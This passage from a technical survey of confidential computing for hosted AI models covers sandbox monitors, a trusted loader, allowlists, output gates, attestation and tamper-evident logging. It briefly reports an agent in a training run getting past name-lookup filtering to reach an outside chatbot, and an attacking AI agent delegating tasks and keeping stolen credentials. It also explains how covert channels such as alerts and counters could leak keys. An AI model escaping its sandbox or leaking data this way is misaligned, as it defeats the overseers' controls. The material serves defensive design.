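The split depends on a short list of sensitive instructions, which control the page tables, the handling of interrupts, the kernel's access to programs' memory, and communication with the TDX Module. The developers replace each of them in the kernel's source code with a call to the monitor. Only the firmware and the monitor load at first, so attestation covers both. The monitor then scans the kernel for any sequence of bytes that would form a sensitive instruction, and does not start the kernel if it finds one. It also stops the kernel from changing its own code later without a new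 scan.

Without tdcall, the kernel cannot convert pages by itself, so the monitor handles every conversion. The monitor keeps shared memory within a region reserved for devices and never shares a sandbox's pages. The kernel cannot request an attestation report either, so it cannot impersonate the monitor to a user.

Two processor features protect the monitor from the kernel. Protection keys label pages of memory, and the processor checks whether the running code has access to each label. Control-flow checks let the kernel enter the monitor only at its entry point, so the kernel cannot jump past the monitor's tests to a later instruction. If an interrupt arrives while the monitor is running, a gate removes access to the monitor's memory before returning control to the kernel.

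The untrusted program runs in a sandbox with a library that supplies ordinary operating system services. A user checks the attestation report and sends data to the monitor over an encrypted channel. Once that data is in the sandbox, the monitor shuts the sandbox down if the program attempts a system call or hypercall. When an interrupt pauses the program, the monitor saves and clears the registers before the kernel runs. The program returns its result through the monitor, which pads it to a fixed length, encrypts it and passes it to another untrusted program for delivery. At the end of the session, the monitor wipes the sandbox's memory.

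The monitor is small enough for a thorough review. Zhang and colleagues count fewer than 5,000 lines of trusted code, compared with 57,000 in the kernel of Gramine-TDX. That system gives each user a separate virtual machine with a small trusted operating system. Users also have to trust the processor, the TDX Module and the boot firmware. Zhang and colleagues argue for the security of their design through eight claims about what the kernel and sandbox cannot do, and their experiments measure only speed and memory use.

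Those experiments ran five services on an Intel server, and Erebor added between 4.5% and 13.2% to their running times. The largest increase was for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Part of the delay came from threads waiting for one another. Threads normally rely on the kernel to wake them, but the sandbox prevents this, so they keep checking in a loop. The model also took 53% longer to start because the monitor had to approve many changes to the page tables. Programs outside the sandbox slowed down too. Average throughput fell by 5% for a web server and 8% for a file-transfer server.

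One important limit of Erebor is that it protects the user's data better than a hosted model's weights. To save memory, several sandboxes can share one read-only copy of a model, and Zhang and colleagues assume these shared pages contain no secrets. With eight sandboxes, sharing cut memory use from about 36 GB to about 8 GB. An owner who wanted to hide the weights from the guest kernel would have to either keep them in each sandbox's own memory, losing most of that saving, or extend the monitor to protect a shared copy.

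Second, Erebor runs only on CPUs. Adding GPU support would not be simple, because the GPU driver that Yang and colleagues traced converts private pages to shared ones while launching calculations. The monitor would have to allow these conversions without letting a hostile driver put plaintext in the shared buffers. The prototype also disables loadable kernel modules, which GPU drivers usually are, although the design allows the monitor to scan modules before they are loaded.

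Like Hunt and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and shared processor hardware. They suggest sending output at fixed intervals, giving each sandbox its own processor cores, and limiting how often it can exit. *IOValve*, a proposal for processing confidential data on a large scale, moves the sandbox's enforcement to a programmable network device. All network traffic passes through this device, which is physically separate from the processor running the untrusted software, so the two do not share caches or other hardware that could carry signals.

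### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's 2025 design instead never gives most of the serving software access to the decrypted data. Besides running calculations, an inference server queues requests, groups them into batches and decides which accelerator handles each one, and engineers change this code often. Auditing all of it after every change would be slow, so Anthropic treats it as untrusted and trusts only a small loader, which runs on a separate virtual machine.

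The loader looks like an accelerator to the inference server, and Anthropic calls it a "virtual accelerator". The server sends it encrypted data and a request to run a program. The loader decrypts the data, sends it to the real accelerator, and returns encrypted results. It doesn't need information about the model's architecture. It receives the weights encrypted and never releases them.

The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure continuous integration server, an automated system that builds and tests code. If it ran any program it received, an attacker could submit one that copies out the weights. The signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the program. An attacker who takes over the inference server can still drop requests or send strange ones, but cannot run new code on the decrypted weights. Anthropic aims for confidentiality to hold as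 long as the loader runs correctly, whatever the rest of the system does.

The reviewers have to consider what a program would reveal to a caller who chooses its inputs. Suppose they approve a program that multiplies any list of numbers by one of the model's weight matrices and returns the product. This calculation is a normal part of inference, but a caller can use it to extract the weights. If the input is a 1 followed by zeros, the product is the first row of the matrix, and moving the 1 along gives the next row. Extracting a matrix with 4,096 rows would take 4,096 calls. Encrypting the results does not help if the attacker can read what the caller receives. The reviewers therefore have to approve programs that return finished tokens rather than intermediate results where they can.

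Anthropic says it was researching a version, described in its report with Pattern Labs, that runs the loader in a full TEE. The version it was building in June 2025 instead relied on the hypervisor to isolate the loader's virtual machine. That version used a trusted platform module, a security chip that records a hash of each stage of start-up, to prove to the key server that the machine was running the approved loader with debugging off.

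Anthropic described this as early work and said it was too soon to predict specific designs or features. Its account does not show that the loader was handling users' requests, and it gives neither the size of the loader's code nor any measured overhead, so the design is best read as a plan under development. Unlike Ryoan and Erebor, it also depends on trusting the hypervisor.

### Lists of permitted destinations

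Most deployments have a simpler defence, a list of the addresses that the TEE may contact. On AWS, the proxy that serves a Nitro Enclave reads this list from vsock-proxy.yaml.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about outdated lists of allowed addresses, which are easy to miss because leftover entries cause no errors. Lists tend to grow because a new version of the software fails until someone adds any new address it needs, but keeps working if nobody removes the old ones. Keeping the list with the enclave's source code and reviewing the two together makes unused entries easier to spot.

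An allowlist entry can also allow more than it appears to. An enclave might need to download encrypted weights from a cloud storage service that many customers use at the same address. An attacker inside the enclave could upload data to their own account on that service. Because the connection is encrypted and goes to an approved address, the proxy cannot distinguish the upload from a legitimate request. Where possible, the operator should allow only one storage account, or place a separate service in front of the storage that can only fetch named files. The operator can also remove the storage and key server entries once the model has loaded, leaving only the connection for users' requests.

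Rules that restrict network connections need matching rules for name lookups, because a lookup can carry data even when the connection it leads to is blocked. According to an OpenAI account reported by the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past name-lookup filtering on 20 September 2026 and reached an outside chatbot. The agent was running in a sandbox, not a TEE.

A list enforced by the guest kernel fails once an attacker controls that kernel, and one enforced by the host's proxy fails if the host is dishonest. Enforcing the list in both places stops either attacker acting alone, but not a compromised guest working with a dishonest host. Ryoan and Erebor do not rely on a list once the program has the user's data. The program cannot open its own connections, and trusted code encrypts the program's result for that user, so a host that redirects the message delivers only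 ciphertext.

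## Deciding who can read the outputs and enforce the rules

Even when a hosted model can export only its answers, someone has to decide who may decrypt them on the way out, because that determines how much oversight is possible. An output gate, which is any component that can record, refuse, alter or slow outgoing data, can judge a message's content only if it can read the message.

### Where the encryption ends

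In one of two approaches that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, encryption ends at the service provider, which decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the TEE. The answer also returns through the provider. Because the provider can read both the prompt and the answer, it can log conversations, filter answers and investigate complaints.

In the other approach, data stays encrypted from the user's device into the TEE. The user's software can check the attestation report, or it can use a key server whose policy lets only the attested TEE decrypt the prompt. Using a key server leaves the software less to do, but the user then has to trust whoever can edit the policy.

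With end-to-end encryption, a 2 KB reply containing a recipe looks the same to the host as one containing the key to the model's weights and some padding, so the host can only count, delay or block messages. Any rule about content has to be enforced inside the protected system, where the provider's staff can't observe it.

Anthropic's 2025 design falls between the two. One server decrypts each request, turns it into tokens, and encrypts it again before passing it on, so a filter could run there. The user's privacy then depends on who can get into that server. Anthropic calls the server's security equally important but does not describe it.

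End-to-end encryption also fails if the TEE encrypts the answer for the wrong person. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes such a weakness in Venice, a service that resells access to models running in other companies' TEEs. The key for encrypting the answer is sent in a header outside the encrypted request, and Venice's server rewrites that header every time. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its server, could substitute their own key and read the answers, even though the model was running in a genuine TEE. A safer format would put that key inside the encrypted request, where the reseller could not change it.

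### Four places for an output gate

The table assumes end-to-end encryption, except for the provider-run server, which needs the provider to decrypt the traffic.

| Position of the gate | Log content? | Filter content? | Cap volume? | Whom one has to trust | If an attacker takes over the model server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everyone whose code runs in that TEE | The attacker can switch off the gate and falsify its logs |
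| In a separate monitor or second TEE | Yes, if the user's encryption ends there | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | The gate's developers and the hardware maker | The gate keeps working, but only helps if the server has no other way out |
| In a provider-run server outside | Yes | Yes | Yes | The provider, with every prompt and answer | The gate keeps working and can refuse data it cannot read |
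| At the network link | No, only sizes, times and addresses | No | Yes | The link's operator to apply the cap, but not to keep the content secret | The cap holds, but anything small enough can leave |

A gate in the model server is the easiest to build because the answer is already available there in readable form. It is a reasonable defence against a model that writes something harmful while the surrounding software works properly, but it offers little protection against an attacker who exploits a bug in that software.

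Moving the gate to a second TEE separates the two, but the user's encrypted connection then has to end at the gate, because the gate couldn't read answers that the model server had encrypted directly for the user. The gate therefore needs one encrypted link to the model server and another to the user. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, has a separate "Output Guard" TEE that checks message summaries against the company's standards.

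A second TEE cannot force the model server to use it, so a compromised server can still leak data to a dishonest host through shared memory unless a monitor like Erebor's blocks that path. Designers who can't get such a monitor to work with their GPUs have to rely on the host to prevent this leak.

A provider-run server does not have this problem if the provider is honest and all traffic passes through the server. It also gives investigators the most information. But the provider's employees, and anyone who breaks into the server, may be able to read the conversations.

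The network link is a poor place to judge answers but a good place for a backup control, because a cap there still applies if the content filter has a bug. A design could therefore put the filter in a second TEE and the cap at the link, so that an attacker who defeats one must still get past the other.

### Making a rule checkable

When a gate runs inside a TEE, the people it is supposed to protect cannot see it. Attestation can show them which gate is running, but only if the hash covers the gate's settings as well as its code.

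Suppose an approved gate has a cap of 10 MB an hour. If the cap is part of the measured image, raising it to 10 GB changes the hash, and the key server does not release the keys. If the gate reads the cap from a file that the host supplies at start-up, the host can raise it without changing the hash. The same applies to the filter's rules, the version of any classifier, the list of permitted addresses, and the log destination. Miller describes the basic method of auditing these services as a search for such gaps, meaning anything the host could change about what runs, or what it can reach, without leaving a trace in the attestation.

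When settings change too often for everyone to approve each new hash, a gate can contain a fixed public key and accept any rules signed with the matching private key. Attestation of that gate would show who can change the rules, but not what the current rules are. A public log of every signed version would let outsiders check later which rules were in force. *OpenPcc* (2026) applies a similar idea to software, combining CPU and GPU attestation with tamper-proof software logs that others can verify. Its prototype runs on Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100.

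NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a single check at start-up, before the TEE receives any secrets. That check doesn't cover changes an administrator later makes to a setting, even if the setting's starting value was measured. The gate should therefore either reject changes while it is running or restart and go through attestation again when a setting changes.

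The model owner needs to check that the gate filters answers and does not release the weights, while the user needs to check that it keeps no copies of the conversation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls for mutual attestation, in which both parties check the TEE. One measured gate can satisfy both if they agree on what it should do.

The user's software also needs a trustworthy list of acceptable hashes. If the provider can edit that list on its own server, it can approve a gate that copies every answer. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how sol pbc avoids this in its journal app, which can send entries to a model in Microsoft's cloud. The company compiles the list into the app's open-source release, so it can't change the list without visibly sending everyone a new version. The app also refuses processor firmware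 below a minimum version, and if any check fails, it sends nothing.

### From source code to the running program

A hash is only useful to an auditor who knows which source code produced it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider two ways of sharing the code. The model owner and the service provider can own it jointly, which lets each check that the program doesn't harm their interests. Publishing it as open source lets the user check it too. A user who can't inspect the code has to trust the model owner as well as the provider.

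Carefully reviewing the source code gives little assurance if one party controls the build, the process that turns the code into a program. During the build, a model owner could add a function that copies out users' prompts, or a provider could add one that copies out the weights, and neither would appear in the published source. An outsider could also tamper with the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which reported that build utilities for SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with malware.

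A reproducible build removes the need to trust whoever built the program, because the other parties can repeat the build and compare the results. Every step has to give identical output each time, including compiling the code, assembling it into a container image and packaging that image for the TEE. Even a recorded build time can change the hash.

Where a build is not reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source. This is harder than comparing two hashes, and changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor. For that reason, the security firm Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem when it reviewed Meta's Private Processing. Alternatively, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest having a third party or an open-source project build the program and publish evidence that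 it matches the source.

Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish the full serving software for its confidential service, so that independent auditors can check that the software does not log, export or leak data. This would include the code a gate depends on, but auditors would still need to confirm that the published code matches the program that is running.

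### Bugs and bypasses in attested services

An attested gate can still contain a bug. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the things its confidential containers do not cover, along with availability attacks and the security of networks and storage outside the TEE.

NEAR AI, a company that runs models in TEEs, had such a problem in November 2026. Its servers used SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Miller explains that one SGLang function for updating weights can turn incoming data into running code, so it is meant to require an administrator's password. NEAR AI had not set one. The company's proxy was supposed to block outsiders from SGLang's administrative functions, but it had a bug, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker got through and ran malicious code.

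Outside reviewers had come close to preventing this. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. It noted the missing password in August and warned in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to those functions, but it missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. At Venice, four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, overlooked the exposed answer key. Miller says the only professional audit of this software was a 2025 audit of dstack, a component that several of these services share. These cases show that open code lets people find faults, but they don't show how many faults a better-funded audit would catch.

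The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them, which exposed a leak at another provider, Phala. Phala had a server running in a developer bypass mode, and the intruder had also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Both the user's software and the key server need to reject a machine running in developer bypass mode.

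Attestation also doesn't show whether a policy is wise. A gate's hash will match the expected value even if its list of banned words blocks medical advice and misses attack instructions written in another language.

### Withdrawn versions that still receive keys

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the reuse of a withdrawn, flawed version a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Old policies pose the same danger. If last month's gate had no content filter, or had a cap a thousand times higher, an attacker could start that gate instead of the current one and still pass attestation.

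The withdrawn hash has to be removed from the lists in users' software as well as from the key server's list, and it may not be possible to update the users' copies. A hash compiled into an app, as in sol pbc's design, is hard for the company to change secretly, but a user who never updates the app may keep trusting a version that everyone else has rejected.

Removing a hash also doesn't stop copies that are already running, because they obtained the keys when they started. The operator has to shut them down, and a dishonest operator may not. Up-to-date user software can at least refuse to send them prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server to decrypt weights, which would reveal an old version that tries to decrypt them again.

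A single key server also gives whoever runs it the final say over which gate counts as safe. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the trusted code and run their own key servers. If the model owner held the key to the weights and the customer held the key to its own data, neither could weaken the gate alone. But both would have to approve an urgent fix, and the service would stop if either was slow.

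### The dispute over privacy and monitoring

Whether anyone besides the user should learn what a gate finds is partly a question of values, and each side has practical arguments. Supporters of private use point out that a provider can be forced to hand over whatever it can read. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT users' logs, including deleted chats, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. The article also describes Confer, an AI assistant that uses TEEs to keep chats unreadable to its operator. Its creator, Moxie Marlinspike, who also created the messaging app Signal, says users have told it things they did not feel free to tell ChatGPT.

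Not everyone on this side is satisfied with TEEs. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device than about ones that send messages to a company's server. They question whether a TEE on that server solves the problem.

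The case for monitoring is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples such as people coordinating across accounts, probing safeguards repeatedly or disguising a threat as routine research. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A filter that checks each request and then discards it could miss such activity.

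In June 2026, Anthropic said it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days when customers used its most capable models. Many regulated firms could not accept this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that they objected to who would review the material, not to the review itself. Banks and law firms have rules about who may see confidential material, and their own staff are already cleared to see it.

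Both companies have since offered a compromise. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that customers can now keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the records for signs of attacks and alerts the customer and Anthropic if it finds any, but Anthropic cannot read the records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the customer's staff can't read them directly either, and that the arrangement does not automatically cover uploaded files or batch results. With OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the company learns only the category and severity of a problem.

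This works well when the customer is a bank that wants to catch someone using stolen credentials, but less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. The provider can still suspend the account, but it has to act on a brief signal without seeing the evidence. An honest customer flagged by mistake may have to give up some privacy to appeal, since OpenAI invites customers to share the relevant content when contesting a decision. OpenAI's one exception to its promise is that it retains images for human review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

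These schemes mainly restrict what the provider keeps and who can look at it, but they do not by themselves prevent the provider's servers from handling readable prompts. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues on behalf of OpenAI that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can improve safety and privacy together. That is plausible for a gate whose code outsiders can inspect, but it does not settle who chooses what the gate should look for.

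The safety signal is itself an output, so a compromised gate could use it to leak data. If each alert names one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, it can carry up to 6 bits, and 43 alerts could carry a 256-bit key. A designer should give alerts a fixed format, limit their number and include them in the inventory of paths.

### A classifier's signature before the model runs

Anthropic has not set out a design for its proposed loader that runs only requests signed by a safety classifier, but one version could work like this:

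1. The user encrypts a request for a classifier running in its own attested TEE.
2. The classifier decrypts the request and judges it. If it approves, it signs a hash of the request together with the user's answer key and a number that it never uses again.
3. The classifier passes the request and signature to the loader over an encrypted link.
4. The loader checks that the signature matches the request and that the number is new. If either check fails, the model does not run.

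An attacker who took over the rest of the inference server could not skip the classifier, because the loader would refuse an unsigned request. Including the answer key would stop the attacker from redirecting the reply, and the unique number would stop them from rerunning an approved request.

This arrangement could protect privacy better than a provider-run filter. The classifier has to read the request, but it can refuse without notifying anyone except the user. Someone who thinks a provider should learn about serious threats would consider this a flaw. A privacy advocate might still object to a program that evaluates private text for any purpose besides answering it.

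The signature would also come before the answer exists. A harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful answer, so the system would still need to check each answer before releasing it. And a classifier that handled each request separately would miss the patterns across requests that led Anthropic to keep records for 30 days. It could consult an encrypted history in the customer's storage, but then it would need to detect whether the customer had deleted or withheld part of it.

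## Logging and filtering answers

A gate that can read a model's answers can record them, block them, or do both. Records help an investigator who learns months later that something leaked, but any log entry that leaves the TEE adds to the outgoing data. A filter can stop a leak, but it has to check each answer while the user waits, and blocking too many answers makes the service useless.

### Three grades of log

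Suppose a law firm finds one of its confidential memos for sale and suspects that a hosted model passed it to another customer. An investigator's findings would depend on what the gate recorded.

The most limited kind of log records only the number of messages and the size, time and destination of each. The host can keep it without reading any content. It gives the investigator an upper limit on how much data leaked, since a customer who received 40 MB of answers cannot have received a 16 GB model through them. It also shows who received unusual amounts of data and when. But it can't show whether any answer quoted the memo or contained something as small as a 32-byte key.

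A gate inside the TEE can add a hash of each answer to its log entry. If a customer later hands over a transcript, the investigator can hash it to confirm it is genuine. The gate should mix a random value into each hash and give that value only to the customer. Otherwise, anyone with the log could guess short answers by hashing likely ones and comparing the results.

A more informative log holds encrypted records that can be opened only under stated conditions. The gate encrypts each prompt and answer with a fresh key, then protects that key so that, for example, any two of the model owner, the customer and an outside reviewer can recover it together. Until they open a record, the investigator can see only the sizes and times of prompts and answers. After that, the investigator can read exactly what the model sent and check whether it included the memo.

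The conditions offer little protection unless they are enforced technically. If the provider holds the whole key and only promises not to use it, a court could order it to decrypt everything, or an intruder could steal the key. Using a separate key for each customer and day prevents one approval from opening the entire archive. It also simplifies deletion, because destroying a key makes every copy of its records unreadable. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company's AI servers use this method for their disks, generating new random keys at every reboot and not saving them.

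The most complete log contains the text of every prompt and answer. The investigator can search all of it for the memo, identify who received it, and look for related requests from other accounts. Storage is a minor problem, since a million 2 KB answers take up only 2 GB. The larger problem is that the log becomes an obvious target for theft and legal demands.

A full log also allows slower, more careful checks than a live filter does. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards introduced with the Claude Opus 4 model, says that the company's offline monitors perform better than its real-time ones because they have fewer limits on time and computing power. But offline monitors find a harmful answer only after the user has received it.

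Data that a compromised server leaks through shared memory bypasses the gate, so even the most detailed log will not record it.

### A log is also an export

Logs usually go to engineers and outside monitoring tools, so a logging mistake can undo the TEE's protection. Google Cloud's Confidential Space service, for example, runs programs in confidential virtual machines. According to its documentation, developers can redirect a program's printed output and error messages to Google Cloud's ordinary logging service. With redirection on, if a developer forgets to remove a debugging line that prints each prompt, every prompt leaves the TEE.

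Apple gives two similar examples from conventional AI services. A new software version may start logging user data by accident, and outside researchers would have no way to notice. A server that decrypts incoming traffic may record thousands of requests while engineers are troubleshooting.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends giving operators enough information to fix an outage but not enough to reconstruct anyone's data. From outside the TEE, they can collect processor load, memory use and network status. From inside, they can collect response times, error rates and GPU use, but no prompts or answers. NVIDIA makes the model provider responsible for keeping secrets out of the events that the program emits, and the platform operator decides whether to collect those events. If the provider carelessly includes its own secrets, the operator can therefore receive them without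 doing anything wrong.

Like safety alerts, routine status reports can carry stolen data. A server that reports a 32-bit request counter once a minute could send a 256-bit key in eight minutes by reporting false counts. If the gate rounds the counter to one of 16 levels, each report carries only four bits and the key takes 64 minutes. If the server reports only once an hour, the key takes 64 hours. A designer should therefore replace free-text messages with fixed codes, round the numbers, and send reports on a fixed schedule.

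Someone who controls a TEE's settings may be able to create a log the designers never intended. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a flaw in Meta's system, which loaded some settings after the hardware measured the code. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD setting makes a program load an extra library when it starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that logged every message, and attestation would still have passed. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

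### Keeping the host from editing the log

A TEE usually has to store its log on disks that the host controls. Encrypting and signing each entry prevents the host from reading or forging entries, but the host can still delete or reorder them, or replace the whole log with an older copy. A dishonest host would have good reason to do so if the log recorded a leak to that host.

The usual defence is to number the entries and chain them together:

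1. The gate gives each entry the next number in sequence.
2. It adds a hash of the previous entry.
3. It signs the result with a key that never leaves the TEE.

If the host deletes entry 3 of 5, the numbering has a gap and the hash in entry 4 does not match entry 2. If the host appends an old copy of entry 2, the copy's number is out of sequence.

Chaining does not stop the host from deleting entries at the end of the log. If the host deletes entries 4 and 5 of a five-entry log, the remaining three still form a valid chain. An auditor can detect this only by knowing how long the log should be. The gate can send the latest entry's number and hash to an independent party every few minutes, or store them in a hardware counter that the host cannot turn back. Shorter intervals are safer, because the host can remove anything the gate has written since the last report without being caught.

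Restarts create a related problem because a TEE loses its memory when it shuts down and has to get the end of the log from the host when it starts again. The host can supply a week-old copy, and the gate will continue from there without detecting that a week of entries is missing. To prevent this, the gate has to compare the copy with the outside record before it writes anything new.

The host can also conceal an entire TEE. If ten copies of a server are running and the host presents complete logs from nine, an auditor can't tell from those logs that one is missing. The key server's records can reveal the tenth copy, because every copy needed a key to start. NVIDIA recommends that the security team's monitoring system record each decision to release a key, along with the virtual machine's identity, its software version and the time. An auditor can compare those records with the logs received.

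A log's timestamps also need protection, since the host normally controls a virtual machine's clock. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a clock that combines authenticated time from the network with a hardware timer that the hypervisor cannot influence. Meta uses this clock to reject expired software, but a log could use it for timestamps too.

The host can still destroy the log, but these measures make the destruction visible. Recovering the entries requires a second copy elsewhere. When the gate can't store an entry, stopping the service is usually better than continuing without a log, which would let the host leak data unrecorded. Stopping gives the host an easy way to cause an outage, but the host can do that anyway.

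### What four deployed services let out

Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere offer AI services that they say their own staff cannot look into. Their documents use "log" in two senses. A transparency log is a public list of the software versions a service may run, while operational logs record what the servers are doing. An outsider can check the transparency log to find out which program handles the data, but has to examine the program to learn what it writes to the operational logs.

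Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It has no general-purpose logging, remote shells or debugging tools. Logs and metrics can leave a server only if Apple has specified them in advance, given them a fixed structure and audited them. Apple deletes user data after sending the answer and says it uses that data only to fulfil the request. Its launch post describes no monitoring of prompts for misuse, and the limit on data use would rule out most such monitoring.

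Apple also lets outsiders inspect much of its software. It promised to publish the software image of every production version within 90 days of adding it to the transparency log, and a user's device sends data only to servers running software listed there. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the release of source code for several components, including splunkloggingd, the program that filters outgoing logs. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac to examine what it does. Apple offers up to $50,000 for a configuration fault that accidentally exposes data, and up to $250,000 for a remote attack that obtains a user's request data outside the protected system.

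In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the same requirements apply there and that Apple will publish all the binaries, but that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. Apple (2026) has also released a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young covering May 2025 to April 2026. The firm examined the system for provisioning servers, so the report is weak evidence about what the servers log.

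The service has become more complicated since 2024. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, the contents list of Apple's current security guide includes a gateway for outside tools and an agent that keeps limited information between requests. Both make it harder to check that a user's data disappears once an answer is complete.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes rules that block the export of monitoring data, logs and crash dumps by default. Google makes exceptions based on the sensitivity it assigns to each type of data. For usage statistics, open-source software in separate TEEs combines data from many users and releases only anonymous totals. These totals can include random noise, so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person's data was included.

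When Google's system launched in November 2025, outsiders could check less of it than of Apple's. Google published hashes of its server programs and let auditors examine the programs and source code. The auditor, the security company NCC Group, says in its *Public Report* (2025) that its work covered selected aspects of the system. Google's servers also check one another's attestation against the company's internal reference values. According to the brief, Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. The brief describes looking for attacks on the system itself but doesn't mention reviewing prompts for misuse.

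**Meta.** According to a sysdesign-wiki summary of Meta's April 2025 announcement, the company saw a conflict between keeping data confidential and letting engineers observe the system, so it allows only approved log lines to leave. The white paper's operations sections cover structured and unstructured logs, remote diagnostics, and counters from the software, operating system and GPUs. The unstructured logs deserve the closest attention because it is harder to prove that free text never contains part of a message.

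Meta records hashes of its software with Cloudflare, a separate company, and releases the programs to eligible researchers, but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025) reports that Meta publishes the software partly so that researchers can point out logs that might leak user data. According to the white paper, Cloudflare's record is a simple list, without a cryptographic structure that would let anyone detect a removed entry. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare not to alter it.

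Two audits in 2025 found several ways data might have escaped. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity, and notes that WhatsApp could log sensitive data on the user's phone. NCC Group (2025) found that the hypervisor could attach extra network cards to the virtual machine, through which private data could leave. According to the current white paper, the virtual machine has no network interfaces and sends all its traffic through a few controlled paths.

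Some of Meta's models classify their inputs, so the system may well detect misuse, but Meta says it designed the system so that the company cannot learn the results. The system also hides the size of the messages sent to the classifiers, because a change in size might reveal a verdict. The servers keep nothing after a session ends, and WhatsApp resends the conversation with each new message. Keeping nothing protects users well, but it also prevents anyone from looking for misuse spread across several sessions.

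Cohere's encrypted Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated set of machines. Cohere's *Security Model* says that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read prompts or answers, though they can observe timing, message sizes and which model the customer is using. Cohere describes the build process and the software in the virtual machine as open source, while some of the underlying firmware is closed. The page does not mention operational logs or monitoring for misuse, so a customer would have to look for both in the code.

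| Service | What the operator receives | What outsiders can check | Monitoring for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Logs and metrics specified in advance | Published software images, source code of the log filter, a research version of the server | None described |
| Google | Anonymous statistics, with other data blocked by default | Hashes of server programs and a summary of an outside audit | Detection of attacks on the system, but no described review of prompts |
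| Meta | Approved log lines, counters and diagnostics | Programs released to eligible researchers, hashes recorded by Cloudflare | Some models classify inputs, but Meta says it cannot learn the results |
| Cohere | Timing, message sizes and the model in use; logs not mentioned | Open-source software, repeatable builds and attestation | Not mentioned |

Apple's approach to operational logs is the easiest to defend, because a short list of permitted entries is much easier to review than a general log with the sensitive parts removed. It suits a company that needs to know whether its servers are working, but it would not help a model owner find out which customer extracted a dangerous answer.

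### Formats, patterns and surprising text

Filters differ in how much of an answer's meaning they can evaluate. The simplest filters evaluate none of it but give the strongest guarantees.

A format rule limits the answer to a fixed structure. If a model sorts documents into eight categories and can return only a category number, each answer carries at most three bits, whatever the model does. Adding a free-text field removes most of this benefit, since the field can hold anything. Padding answers to a fixed length, as Erebor does, also hides their size. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system did not hide answer sizes.

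A chat service can't restrict its answers this tightly, but it can remove variation that readers would not miss. A gate can delete invisible characters, reduce repeated spaces to one, and replace look-alike letters with the standard ones. It should also block images from unapproved web addresses, because a chat program contacts an image's address to display it, and that address can contain data from the conversation.

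A pattern rule searches for text with a recognisable shape, such as a card number, a password prefix or a long run of random characters. It can also search for exact copies of secrets stored in the gate, including fake ones planted as bait. These rules run fast, and an auditor can read them in an afternoon. They produce false alarms when harmless text has the same shape. For example, a 256-bit key written in hexadecimal is 64 characters long, and so is a SHA-256 file hash, which is common in software documentation. Card numbers contain a check digit, but one random number in ten passes that check by chance.

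Pattern rules also fail when the model changes the form of the data. It can spell out a number in words, translate a password hint into another language, or split a document across several answers.

A perplexity check is less dependent on a particular shape. Perplexity measures how surprising a reference language model finds a text. The reference model reads the text one token at a time and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

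exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

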